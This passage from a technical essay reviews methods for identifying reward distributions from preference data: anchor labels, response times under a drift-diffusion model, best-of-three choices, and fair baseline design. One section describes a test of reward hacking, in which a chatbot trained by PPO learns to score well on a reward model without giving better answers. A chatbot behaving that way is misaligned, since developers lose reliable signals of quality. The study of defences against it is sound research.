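The result with wrong grades is less reassuring than it sounds, because recovery is scored by correlation, which can be high even when the estimates are far from the true values. Suppose a researcher applied the threshold formulas to responses A and B after 40% of the grades had changed at random. The estimates would be r = 0.71 and s = 1.13 for A, when both should be 1, and r = 0.92 and s = 1.45 for B, when both should be 2. B's estimated mean is less than half the true value, yet the two responses are still in the right order. Random errors are also a milder test than consistent bias. If a grader consistently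 overrated long answers, the estimates for those answers would shift in one direction, and more grades wouldn't correct the shift.

### Why did the preference-only model do worse?

Fang and colleagues prove that votes can't determine an overall shift or multiplier, but neither affects correlation, so the Gaussian baseline's weaker correlations must have some other cause.

One candidate is a separate shift and multiplier for each prompt. About a third of the variation in the true s depends only on the prompt. If the baseline got every ratio of spreads within a prompt right but gave all prompts the same average spread, its predicted votes would be perfect, but its correlation with the true s would be only about 0.8. The means have the same problem. In this simulation, the true rewards for every prompt average zero. If a model shifted each prompt's rewards by a different constant, and those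 constants varied as much as the true rewards do, the correlation for r would drop to about 0.7. This could affect the Bradley–Terry baseline too. *ResponseRank* (2025), which introduces a reward model that also learns from the strength of preferences, warns that votes support meaningful comparisons only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

Limited data is a second possible explanation. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) fits a similar Gaussian model to preferences between the outputs of diffusion models, which mostly generate images. It points out that one pair constrains only the sum of the two variances, so it takes many comparisons to identify which output causes the disagreement.

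Anchor labels are much more informative than votes about a response's spread. Suppose two responses have equal spreads and the better one wins 84% of votes. One grade with thresholds one standard deviation above and below a response's mean carries about as much information about that response's spread as ten votes on the pair. This comparison favors the votes, because it assumes the researcher already knows the other response's spread and both means.

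The third possible explanation is optimisation. Training stops when validation results stop improving, and if the estimated spreads have little effect on the predicted votes, they could still be far from their best values at that point.

In the simulation, the model with anchor labels also predicted votes better than the baseline. Resolving the ambiguity in r and s can't produce that improvement by itself, because observationally equivalent parameters predict identical votes. At least part of the baseline's disadvantage must therefore come from limited data or poor optimisation. Per-prompt ambiguity may explain much of the rest, but correlations pooled across prompts can't separate these causes.

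Fang and colleagues didn't include a model trained only on anchor labels, which would have been a useful comparison. Since grades identify both parameters without any votes, such a model might have recovered r and s almost as well as the combined model. In that case, the experiment would mainly show that absolute grades are better data than votes for this purpose. If the combined model had done much better, that would suggest the two kinds of data complement each other.

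The simulation still shows that the method can work with a realistic amount of data. A network could easily have failed to learn two functions of 20 inputs from 10,000 noisy examples. For the one ground truth tested, adding coarse grades to votes produced better estimates than votes alone, even when many grades were missing or wrong. Developers who can collect such grades have a good reason to try them.

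### Thresholds that mean the same thing everywhere

The simulation gives the model the exact thresholds that generated the labels, in the same units as the true rewards. Real annotators don't have these numbers. They might call an answer "acceptable" or "excellent", and the researcher would have to assign a value of τ to each word.

An arbitrary assignment does little harm if everyone applies the words consistently. Choosing 0 and 10 for the thresholds instead of 0 and 1 would multiply every r and s by ten. The real difficulty is that annotators may have stricter standards for some prompts than for others. If their actual thresholds on a prompt are t₁ and t₂ but the model assumes τ₁ and τ₂, the formulas return

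r̂ = τ₁ + (τ₂ − τ₁)(r − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

ŝ = s (τ₂ − τ₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

For example, suppose the model sets the thresholds at 0 and 1, but on questions about gun control annotators don't call an answer excellent until its utility reaches 2. A response with r = 1 and s = 1 then reaches the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 16% of the time, and the model estimates r = 0.5 and s = 0.5.

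This error is a shift and a multiplier that depend on the prompt, which votes can't detect. Anchor labels therefore allow comparisons between prompts only if the thresholds are comparable across prompts. That assumption is more concrete than a common reward scale, and researchers could study it, for instance by asking the same annotators to grade a few standard answers to many prompts. The simulation can't test this assumption because it applies the same thresholds to every prompt.

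### Results on real preferences

Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama language models as reward models on four preference datasets. Human annotators supplied the votes in MultiPref (about 8,000 training pairs), HelpSteer2 (about 9,000) and HelpSteer3 (about 20,000). In PersonalLLM (40,000), the ten "annotators" are reward models. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each response and left out pairs whose votes split evenly. Excluding these pairs removes evidence that some responses are equally good on average, so it probably makes reward gaps look larger than they are.

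All three sets of anchor labels came from models rather than people. One set came from Skywork, an existing reward model, and two came from the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DeepSeek models graded each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, with half the total weight on following instructions and factual correctness. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each judge's scores on the training data.

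They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table gives accuracy for Llama models with 3 billion (3B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters. The last column gives the accuracy of the judge that supplied the anchor labels.

| Reward model | MultiPref, 3B | HelpSteer3, 3B | MultiPref, 8B | HelpSteer2, 8B | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
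| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 87.1% | – |
| Bradley–Terry, hard labels | 75.9% | 77.7% | 69.0% | 85.1% | – |
| Gaussian, votes only | 73.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% | 88.2% | – |
| Skywork anchors | 82.1% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-Pro anchors | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 88.8% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-Flash anchors | 80.4% | 83.8% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 81.7% |

Anchor labels helped most where the baselines were weakest. On MultiPref, the 3B model gained at least 2.5 points over its best baseline, and 6.2 points with Skywork's labels. On HelpSteer2, where the 8B baselines were accurate, two of the three anchored models scored slightly below the Gaussian baseline. The largest improvement was in a 1B model trained on MultiPref, which scored 44.7% with soft labels alone, worse than guessing, and 67.0% with Skywork's labels.

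The gains were smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. For 3B models trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy was 60.3% to 60.9% without anchor labels and 61.4% to 63.0% with them. For PersonalLLM, it was 59.2% to 59.5% without the labels and 60.7% to 61.2% with them. On MultiPref, the model with DeepSeek-Flash labels scored 58.2%, below the soft-label Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

These results don't show that the models recovered r and s. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher r, and a simpler explanation for at least part of the gains is that the reward models learned from a stronger judge. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any model trained on MultiPref votes, so even coarse grades from it provide useful information about which answers are good. The votes or the Llama models' own knowledge must also have contributed, because several models trained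 with DeepSeek-Flash labels outperformed DeepSeek-Flash itself.

Other work suggests that information about absolute quality can improve reward models. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen et al. (2026) train a model that links its reward distribution to regions of a rating scale. They report accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Their analysis of the scores suggests that the model captures absolute quality as well as rankings.

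The meaning of s is also less clear on real data than in the simulation. A simulated grade is a random draw from the same distribution of utilities that produces the votes, so two grades of one response can differ because judges disagree. Skywork gives a response one fixed score, and Fang and colleagues set the DeepSeek models to minimise randomness. Grades from such a judge contain no information about how much people disagree. If a reward model could predict the judge perfectly, the anchor loss would push s towards zero for most responses, however divisive they were. The estimated s therefore reflects both how much annotators disagree and how hard the judge's score is to predict.

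### The reward-hacking test

Reward hacking occurs when a chatbot learns to produce responses that score well on the reward model without being better. To test for it, Fang and colleagues used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to guide a 1-billion-parameter Llama chatbot. They then scored the chatbot's responses to 500 new prompts with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, as a stand-in for true quality.

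In best-of-N selection, the chatbot wrote up to 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. The anchored models beat all the baselines, and the one with Skywork labels did best. The reward models were also used in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly updates the chatbot to earn higher rewards. The anchored models remained stable throughout training. The hard-label Bradley–Terry and preference-only Gaussian models deteriorated quickly, although they had performed about as well as the soft-label Bradley–Terry model in best-of-N selection.

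The scale of the rewards may partly explain this contrast. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the responses, whereas PPO balances the size of the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Hard labels produce larger reward gaps, and votes alone leave the Gaussian model's scale undetermined, so both models' rewards could have been too large relative to a fixed penalty. Rewards that are too close together cause the opposite problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model gives a weak training signal if the rewards of the chatbot's responses barely vary. They call this variation "reward variance", but it is the variation in r between responses, not s². Malik et al. (2026), in *RewardBench 2*, accordingly check how well their benchmark scores correlate with performance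 in both best-of-N selection and PPO. Rescaling each reward model to the same typical gap before PPO would show how much of the anchored models' stability comes from scale.

Fang and colleagues also tried ranking responses by a quantile of the estimated utility distribution:

r̂ + Φ⁻¹(p) ŝ

where p is the chosen quantile. Any p below 0.5 penalises responses with a large ŝ. Lower quantiles selected responses that UltraRM rated more highly, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that penalising uncertainty makes selection more reliable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends the same kind of pessimism as a defence against reward hacking, but for cases where the reward model itself is uncertain. That is probably what helped here as well. UltraRM is a single judge, so avoiding responses that divide people has no obvious benefit on its scores, while avoiding responses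 whose r̂ is unreliable does.

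## What do response times and three-way choices add to preferences?

Response times can show how strongly a judge prefers one response to another, and choices among three responses can show which utilities rise and fall together. Both depend only on differences between utilities, so neither can replace anchor labels for setting the zero point of a prompt's rewards. Response times can set the unit of the rewards, but only if a particular model of decision-making is right.

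### Evidence that accumulates

The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate v, which is the judge's utility for response A minus the utility for response B. Random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time is added to this drift. The judge chooses A if the evidence reaches the upper boundary b first, and B if it reaches −b first.

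Suppose b = 1, and code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The evidence at the moment of decision is then the same number as the choice. Since the noise averages zero, the average final evidence equals the drift rate times the average duration:

mean choice = v × mean time

So v is the mean choice divided by the mean time. To get the two means separately, let P be the probability of choosing A. The average of e^(−2v × evidence) stays at 1 throughout the process, so

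P e^(−2v) + (1 − P) e^(2v) = 1

This gives P = σ(2v), a mean choice of tanh(v) and a mean time of tanh(v)/v.

| v | Share choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time | Choice ÷ time | Answers needed, votes only | Answers needed, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 130 | 110 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 | 1,400 | 210 |
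| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 | 10,000 | 300 |

The last two columns show how many answers it takes to estimate v with a standard error of 0.1, calculated from variance formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025). It is hard to tell a strong preference from a very strong one using votes alone, because nearly everyone chooses A in both cases, but response times keep getting shorter as the preference gets stronger.

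If the boundary is b rather than 1, the share choosing A is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula, so votes identify only the product of b and v. Doubling b and halving v leaves the votes unchanged but makes the average decision four times as long, so response times can separate b from v. But multiplying v, b and the standard deviation of the noise by the same number changes neither votes nor times. If the noise is greater for questions about gun control than for birthday poems, v is again measured in different units for different prompts.

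### When everyone shares one reward function

Sawarni and colleagues assume that all judges have the same reward function. Under that assumption, votes alone identify v if the boundary is known, and response times only make the estimate more precise.

Judges usually see each pair once, so a researcher can't average the choices and times for a pair. One option is to train a network to predict the mean time, t, from the features of the pair, then choose v to minimise (Y − vt)², where Y is the choice. Any error in t then goes straight into v. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise

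[Y − (T − t)v₀ − vt]²

where T is the recorded time and v₀ is a rough first estimate of v from votes. If v₀ is close to v, the two terms containing t nearly cancel and leave Y − vT, so errors in t matter much less.

One experiment used random neural networks as the true reward functions and the drift-diffusion model to simulate choices and response times for 2,000 pairs. The preference-only baseline was the Bradley–Terry model. The experiment scored each method by its mean squared error and its regret, the true reward lost by picking whichever response the fitted model scores higher.

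| Boundary | Error, votes only | Error, simple loss | Error, corrected loss | Regret, votes only | Regret, simple loss | Regret, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

The squared errors are hard to compare because the fitting procedure did not use the boundary's value. Fitting to votes then estimates the reward multiplied by the boundary, while the corrected loss estimates the reward divided by it, so some of the gap in error may come from the different units. Regret doesn't depend on the units, and adding response times reduced it by 15% to 18% at these three boundaries, with the simple loss doing almost as well as the corrected one.

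Sawarni and colleagues also took real images from Pick-a-Pic, a text-to-image preference dataset, and simulated choices and response times using an existing reward model as the ground truth. The corrected loss again had the lowest error and regret. But in every experiment, the simulated judges followed the timing model that the method assumes.

Real response times include a delay for reading, which the researcher has to subtract. Sawarni and colleagues state that a mistake in this delay has only a second-order effect on the reward estimates. That doesn't seem right, because the mistake shifts both T and the estimate of t, so it cancels in T − t and the correction can't remove it. A flexible model then returns the mean choice divided by the wrong mean time. With an overlooked delay of 0.1, the estimate is 0.88 when v is 1 and 1.66 when v is 2. For small delays, the error is roughly proportional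 to the delay. It is also larger for strong preferences, so rescaling the rewards wouldn't fix it.

### Why divided populations are harder

Suppose 40% of judges have v = 3 and the other 60% have v = −1. The average is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so A has the higher average utility. But the mean choice is

0.4 × 0.995 − 0.6 × 0.762 = −0.06

and B wins 53% of the votes. A judge with v = 3 is three times as far from indifference as a judge with v = −1, but still casts only one vote.

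Dividing by the mean time doesn't help. The mean time is 0.4 × 0.332 + 0.6 × 0.762 = 0.59, which gives a ratio of −0.10. Within each group, the total of the choices equals v times the total time spent, so the pooled ratio is an average of v weighted by time. The minority makes up 40% of the judges but accounts for only 22% of the total time because it decides quickly.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each choice before averaging. Their estimate of the average v is

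(1/n) Σ zᵢ w(tᵢ)

where zᵢ is judge i's choice, tᵢ is the time it took, and n is the number of judges. They derive the one smooth weight function w for which the weighted choices of judges with any given v average exactly v. With b = 1, it gives these weights:

| Response time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

In the example, the minority's weighted choices average 3 and those of the majority average −1, so the overall average is 0.6. This works even if each judge is anonymous and answers only once.

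The weighting makes the estimate noisier. When judges are close to indifferent, the weighted estimate has about three times the variance of an estimate from votes alone, because a few very fast answers get large weights. In a small sample, the votes-only estimate may therefore be closer to the true value, even though it is biased.

The weights depend on b, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest answers. Very fast decisions are rarer when the boundary is further away, and at the extreme their frequency depends much more on b than on v. They compute L(λ), the average of e^(−λt) across responses, which for large λ depends almost entirely on the fastest ones. Their estimate of the boundary is

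[log L(λ) − log L(4λ)] / √(2λ)

and λ grows slowly with the sample size. To handle many different pairs, they assume that each judge's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and they regress the weighted choices on the differences in features between the two responses. The result is an estimate of the population's average feature weights.

### Testing the weighted estimate

The first simulation by Echenique and colleagues has one pair of options, a boundary of 1.25 and an average v of 0.25. Individual values of v follow either a uniform or a skewed distribution, and the samples range from 1,000 to 1 million judges. The second has four features with average weights of 0.25, −0.15, 0.10 and −0.30. Individual weights vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the samples go up to 10 million. Both simulations use mean squared error over 50 repetitions.

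The preference-only baseline was a Bradley–Terry model that received the true boundary. Its error stopped falling as the sample size grew, while the error of the response-time estimate kept falling. Estimating the boundary instead of using its true value made the response-time estimate only moderately worse.

The size of the baseline's remaining error depends on how divided the judges are. In the simulation with one pair and values distributed uniformly from −0.25 to 0.75, the baseline converges to 0.223 instead of 0.25. This estimate is 11% too low but has the correct sign, so the error is much milder than the reversal in the 40/60 example.

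The simulated times contained no reading delay, and all the judges shared one boundary. Echenique and colleagues analyse mathematically what happens when these assumptions fail. A constant delay a adds 3a√(λ/2) to the boundary estimate. A delay of 0.1 is about 7% of the average response time in the uniform case. With their choice of λ, it would add 0.9 to the estimate with 1,000 responses and 1.5 with a million, so the error grows with more data. The true boundary is 1.25. They offer a modified estimator that removes a constant delay, but a delay that varies between judges remains an unsolved problem.

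They suggest that response length could be one of the features affecting v. This would account for a judge who dislikes long answers, but not for one who takes longer to read them. Reading two long answers can slow a decision without favouring either, whereas a change in v always favours one.

If judges have different boundaries, the basic boundary estimate converges to the lowest one in the population, so a few hasty judges could determine the weights for everyone. Echenique and colleagues recommend estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as users of the same annotation interface.

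The method was also tested on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The target was the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate was already close to this target without response times (cosine similarity of 0.993 to 0.994, or about 6.5 degrees away) and closer with them (about 0.998, or about 4 degrees away).

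### Could times reveal the reward variance?

Echenique and colleagues estimate only the average of v, but under the same assumptions one can also estimate its variance from response times. If f₀(t) is the density of response times for an indifferent judge and f₀′(t) is its slope, then the average of 2f₀′(t)/f₀(t) across judges equals the average of v². In the 40/60 example, the average of v² is 4.2, so the variance of v is 4.2 − 0.6² = 3.84. Estimating the variance would take far more data than estimating the average, because it depends even more on the fastest answers.

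The variance of v describes a difference between two utilities. If the utilities are independent, it equals s_A² + s_B², which doesn't show whether A or B is more divisive. With a third response, C, the individual variances follow from the three pairs:

s_A² = ½ (V_AB + V_AC − V_BC)

where V_AB is the variance of the utility difference between A and B, and likewise for the other pairs. Times could thus reduce the minimum number of responses per prompt from four to three, but not to two.

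### Using only the order of the times

*ResponseRank* makes the weaker assumption that annotators answer faster when their preference is stronger, without specifying a formula for the relationship. It applies this assumption within groups of comparable judgements, such as those by one annotator. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds on one pair and 2.3 seconds on another, training encourages a larger reward gap for the first. The loss also includes the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for predicting the wrong winner. A group with only one comparison contributes only this penalty, so votes with and without times can go into the same dataset.

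The simulations use a random neural network with 20 input features as the true reward function. They generate choices and response times in three ways: without noise, with Bradley–Terry choices and separately drawn noisy times, and with the drift-diffusion model. In the two noisy versions, about 8% of choices are errors. Each comparison belongs to one of five groups, and a random multiplier lengthens or shortens all the response times in a group.

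Across 100 runs, the ranking method matched the Bradley–Terry baseline's full-dataset results with only 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The measures were accuracy on new choices and the correlation between true and estimated sizes of reward gaps. The advantage was largest without noise and smallest in the drift-diffusion data, which had the noisiest response times. Shuffling the response times made the method clearly worse, so the improvement came from the information in them.

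Using response times can make results worse if the model of timing is wrong. In the same experiments, a regression that treated times as a fixed function of the reward gap, ignoring differences in speed between groups, did worse than the Bradley–Terry model, which used no times. Ranking all the times together, also without regard to groups, still did slightly better than Bradley–Terry.

Real annotation times were less useful. On MultiPref, training with them gave poor results, possibly because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it before finishing. When pairs were ranked by how many of four annotators agreed instead, the same method raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model.

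Economists have used the order of response times to infer which option is better without estimating by how much. Echenique and colleagues cite *Time Will Tell* by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) as an example. Suppose a larger utility difference always means a faster choice, and that at every time limit more judges have chosen A than B. Then, for a gap of any size, more judges favour A by at least that much than favour B by at least that much, so A must have the higher average utility, even if utilities aren't normally distributed. In the 40/60 example, A leads among the fast answers but B leads by the end, so this method can't show which option is better. The weighted estimate can, but only by relying on the drift-diffusion model.

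### What the best of three reveals

The Gaussian reward model assumes that utilities are independent. In a correlated model, the probability that A beats B becomes

P = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √V_AB)

where V_AB = s_A² + s_B² − 2 Cov(A, B). Each pair now has its own variance. For n responses there are n − 1 reward gaps and n(n − 1)/2 variances, minus one for the arbitrary unit, but only n(n − 1)/2 vote shares. That leaves n − 2 more unknowns than equations however many responses there are.

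*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce the same pairwise votes. It also proves that asking judges for the best of three identifies the means and covariances, except for changes to them that affect no choice.

Three responses with equal means illustrate both results:

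| World | s of A, B and C | Correlation of B and C | Every pair | A best of three | B best | C best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 50–50 | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 1.38, 0.32, 0.32 | 0 | 50–50 | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

In World 2, B and C might be two versions of the same joke. They appeal to the same judges and split those judges' votes, so A wins more often. Its probability of being the best is

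¼ + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ is the correlation between A's lead over B and A's lead over C. Pairwise votes show each lead separately and contain no information about ρ. With unequal means the formula is more complicated, but the probability of beating both still rises with ρ, so a researcher can work backwards from the choices to the correlation. For more than three responses, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues combine overlapping groups of three, using the pairs they share to put them all on one scale.

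World 2 and World 3 can't be told apart even from best-of-three choices. In World 3, A really is more divisive and the utilities are independent, but every choice probability is the same as in World 2, because adding the same random amount to all of a judge's utilities changes no choice. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues therefore make each judge's utilities add up to zero, so the variances are relative to that judge's average. To recover s for each response, a researcher has to assume independence or something equally strong. With independence, the formula for s_A² given earlier applies, and three responses are enough.

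Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested this on simulated judges. They showed each model how a judge ranked four items and asked it to predict the judge's choice between two others. Correlations matter for this task because the first four items reveal something about the judge's taste. The baselines were a logit model, which is the extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two options, and a correlated normal model fitted to pairwise votes. The table gives median accuracy:

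| Means | Covariances | Logit, pairs | Correlated model, pairs | Correlated model, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal | +1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal | Random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Random | None | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Random | +1 or −1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Random | Random | 63% | 68% | 71% |

When the means were equal, the pairwise model did no better than guessing. When the means differed and there were no correlations, it did worse than the logit and estimated correlations that didn't exist. Its estimates could also depend on where the optimisation started. But it matched the best-of-three model in one condition, so pairwise votes can sometimes be enough for good predictions even though they don't determine the covariances.

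The improvement was smaller on real ratings and rankings of films, jokes and sushi. On one version of the Netflix data, the correlated model reached 61% with best-of-three choices and 56% with pairs, but the logit also reached 61%. Average popularity explained most of the choices. Correlations were more useful for designing a menu. The logit's best two-item sushi menu was two kinds of tuna, while the best-of-three model's menu had sea urchin in place of one of them. People disagreed about sea urchin, but it appealed to those who liked tuna less.

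The theoretical guarantee applies to a fixed set of items that judges see repeatedly, whereas a reward model would have to estimate the correlations from features of the text. The number of observations the guarantee requires grows with the square of the number of items and rises steeply if some rankings are rare. Halving the error takes about four times as much data.

### Choosing between the signals

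| Data | What they can identify | Main assumptions | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise votes | Relative gaps and spreads, usually with four or more responses | Normal, independent utilities | Zero and unit for each prompt |
| Votes and anchor labels | Mean and spread of each response | Normal utilities, and thresholds with the same meaning everywhere | Nothing, if the assumptions hold |
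| Votes and exact times | Average gap and its variance, even in a divided population | Drift-diffusion model with the same boundary and noise for everyone | Zero for each prompt, and which of two responses is more divisive |
| Votes and ranked times | Which reward gaps are larger | One reward function, and faster answers to clearer choices within a group | Zero, and the exact size of the gaps |
| Pairs and best of three | Relative gaps and correlations between utility differences | Jointly normal utilities | Zero, unit and individual spreads, unless utilities are independent |

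For a dataset with two responses per prompt, only anchor labels can show which response is more divisive. Response times are the easiest signal to add, since software can record them without asking judges anything. They are most promising when the task is short and the clock stops as soon as the judge chooses. Asking judges to pick the best of three responses gives them more to read, but this method doesn't depend on how fast they read or where they set their standards. None of these studies tested the signals on the same simulated judges, so there is no direct evidence of which recovers rewards most accurately for a given amount of annotation time.

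## What makes a comparison with a preference-only baseline fair?

A reward model that trains on votes and anchor labels might beat a preference-only baseline because it has more data, has a different kind of data, or makes better use of its data. If the amount of data explains the gain, a developer could collect more votes instead. If the kind of data explains it, anchor labels are worth collecting, but a simpler model might learn just as much from them. The new model makes better use of its data only if it beats other models trained on the same labels.

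### Four controls

A control is an extra model that shares some of the full model's advantages and lacks others. Four are useful for a Gaussian model that trains on votes and anchor labels:

| Control | What it tests | What a tie with the full model would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model, anchor labels only | Whether the votes add anything | The votes were unnecessary |
| Bradley–Terry model, votes and anchor labels | Whether separate spreads help | A simpler model would do |
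| Preference-only baseline with extra votes of equal cost | Whether anchor labels are better value than votes | More votes would have worked as well |
| Full model, shuffled anchor labels | Whether the content of the labels matters | The gain came from a side effect of training |

Anchor labels are easy to add to a Bradley–Terry model. Its latent utilities have Gumbel noise, so a response with reward r reaches threshold τ with probability 1 − exp(−e^(r − τ)). Training should fit the thresholds, because the fixed noise sets the model's unit and the true thresholds may be in a different unit. A Gaussian model with one spread for all responses is a cleaner control, because it differs from the full model only in lacking separate spreads.

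Fang and colleagues didn't test a Bradley–Terry model with anchor labels, though they cite earlier work that adds a stronger model's scores, or ratings of separate qualities, to Bradley–Terry training. For their 3B models trained on MultiPref, switching from the soft-label Bradley–Terry model to the Gaussian one raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.5 points. Adding Skywork's labels raised it by another 8.9 points. A Bradley–Terry model with Skywork's labels might have achieved most of that gain too.

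Shuffling gives each response a grade that belongs to another, so the grades carry no information about individual responses. The extra term in the training loss remains, though, and could help by accident, for instance by keeping the rewards from growing too large. The comparison also needs a votes-only model, because random grades push every response towards the same mean and spread. This can make the shuffled model worse, in which case beating it proves little. *ResponseRank* compares its method with both a model trained on shuffled response times and a Bradley–Terry model that uses no times.

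A researcher can also shuffle grades only between responses to the same prompt. This removes the grades' information about which response is better but keeps their information about the prompt as a whole. If the correlation with the true s stays high, most of the gain probably came from putting different prompts on a common scale.

### A labelling budget

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs of responses with three votes each, plus one grade on a three-point scale for each of the 20,000 responses. Reading a response takes 30 seconds and making a decision takes 5. A vote requires reading two responses, so it takes 65 seconds. A grade takes 35 seconds if the annotator has to read the response first, but only 5 if the annotator has already read it to vote.

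| Labels | Number | Time for each | Total | Votes for the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 30,000 | 65 s | 542 hours | 30,000 |
| Grades, collected separately | 20,000 | 35 s | 194 hours | 10,800 |
| Grades, collected while voting | 20,000 | 5 s | 28 hours | 1,500 |

A fair preference-only baseline would therefore have about 40,800 votes if the grades are separate and 31,500 if they aren't.

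Whether the separate grades are worth their cost depends on the parameter. If two evenly matched responses have spreads of 1, and the thresholds are one standard deviation above and below their means, one grade for each response gives as much information about the gap between the means as 1.16 votes on the pair. For 10,000 such pairs, the grades are worth 11,600 votes and cost as much as 10,800, so they roughly break even. For spreads, one grade can be worth about ten votes, as calculated earlier, so matching the grades would take around 100,000 votes. A comparison at equal cost should therefore show a large advantage for the grades in recovering s and perhaps almost none in recovering r.

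Giving up 1,500 votes to collect grades during voting seems well worth it for estimating both parameters. These grades are somewhat less informative than grades collected separately, because a judge's grades and vote come from the same reading and partly repeat each other.

A fair comparison should also give the baseline the voting design that suits it best. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures the researcher's choice of pairs. If the baseline has only two responses per prompt, extra votes on the same pairs can't show which response is more divisive. The same 40,800 votes would cover about 2,270 prompts with four responses each and three votes on each of the six pairs. That design has fewer prompts, but the votes contain information about the responses' relative spreads.

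Real costs can differ from these assumptions. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Each person was randomly assigned either to give every item a number or to say which item in each pair had the higher number. Four of the tasks were:

| Task | Time, comparing | Time, scoring | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring |
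|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 251 s | 342 s | 29% | 31% |
| Rating the relevance of images | 105 s | 185 s | 22% | 27% |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 31 s | 70 s | 13% | 17% |
| Estimating distances between cities | 84 s | 305 s | 17% | 46% |

Shah and colleagues compared the error rates by converting the scores into comparisons, checking which of two items a person had scored higher. Taglines and relevance have no correct answer, so "errors" in those tasks are disagreements between people. Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in all seven tasks. The advantage was smallest for taglines, which are probably the closest of the seven to judging a chatbot's answers. A three-point grade may also be quicker and more reliable than a numerical score.

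These results matter because Fang and colleagues simulate judges who are as reliable when grading as when comparing. If real people grade less reliably than they compare, the simulation overstates the value of anchor labels. A researcher can test this by adding more noise to the simulated grades until the advantage of anchor labels disappears, then asking whether real annotators are likely to be that noisy.

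### When the baseline can't win

Some comparisons have only one possible result. A Bradley–Terry model can't recover s because it has no such parameter, and a Gaussian model can't learn from votes which of a prompt's only two responses is more divisive. Both failures follow from the algebra, so repeating the experiment 20 times adds no evidence for them. The failures also don't measure how well either model uses the information it has.

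Fang and colleagues sensibly left the Bradley–Terry model out of their scores for s. Their Gaussian baseline is harder to judge, because votes determine only some features of its parameters. As calculated earlier, it could predict every vote perfectly and still have a correlation of only about 0.8 with the true s. Against that benchmark, a baseline that scores 0.75 has done nearly as well as possible, but a score of 0.3 indicates a problem beyond what the votes leave undetermined.

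Simulated data can also build in a failure, as with the regression on response times in the *ResponseRank* experiments. In two of the three kinds of simulated data, the regression used the simulation's own formula linking times to reward gaps, but it could not represent differences in speed between groups of judges. To show that ranking times works better than regression, the experiments would also need a regression with a separate speed for each group.

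Running a comparison that the baseline must lose can still be worthwhile. It is a good check on code, because a baseline that *succeeds* at an impossible task has probably received the true values by mistake or started close to them. Suppose a researcher trains the Gaussian baseline twice, once with all spreads starting at 0.5 and once with all of them starting at 2. The two fits should predict nearly the same votes but may return very different spreads. After the researcher adds anchor labels, both starting points should lead to the same spreads. This shows that the labels are doing their job, and it also shows users of preference-only models how arbitrary their reported variances can be. (Weight decay, a common training penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, could make the two baseline fits agree without making either of them right.)

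### Equal tuning

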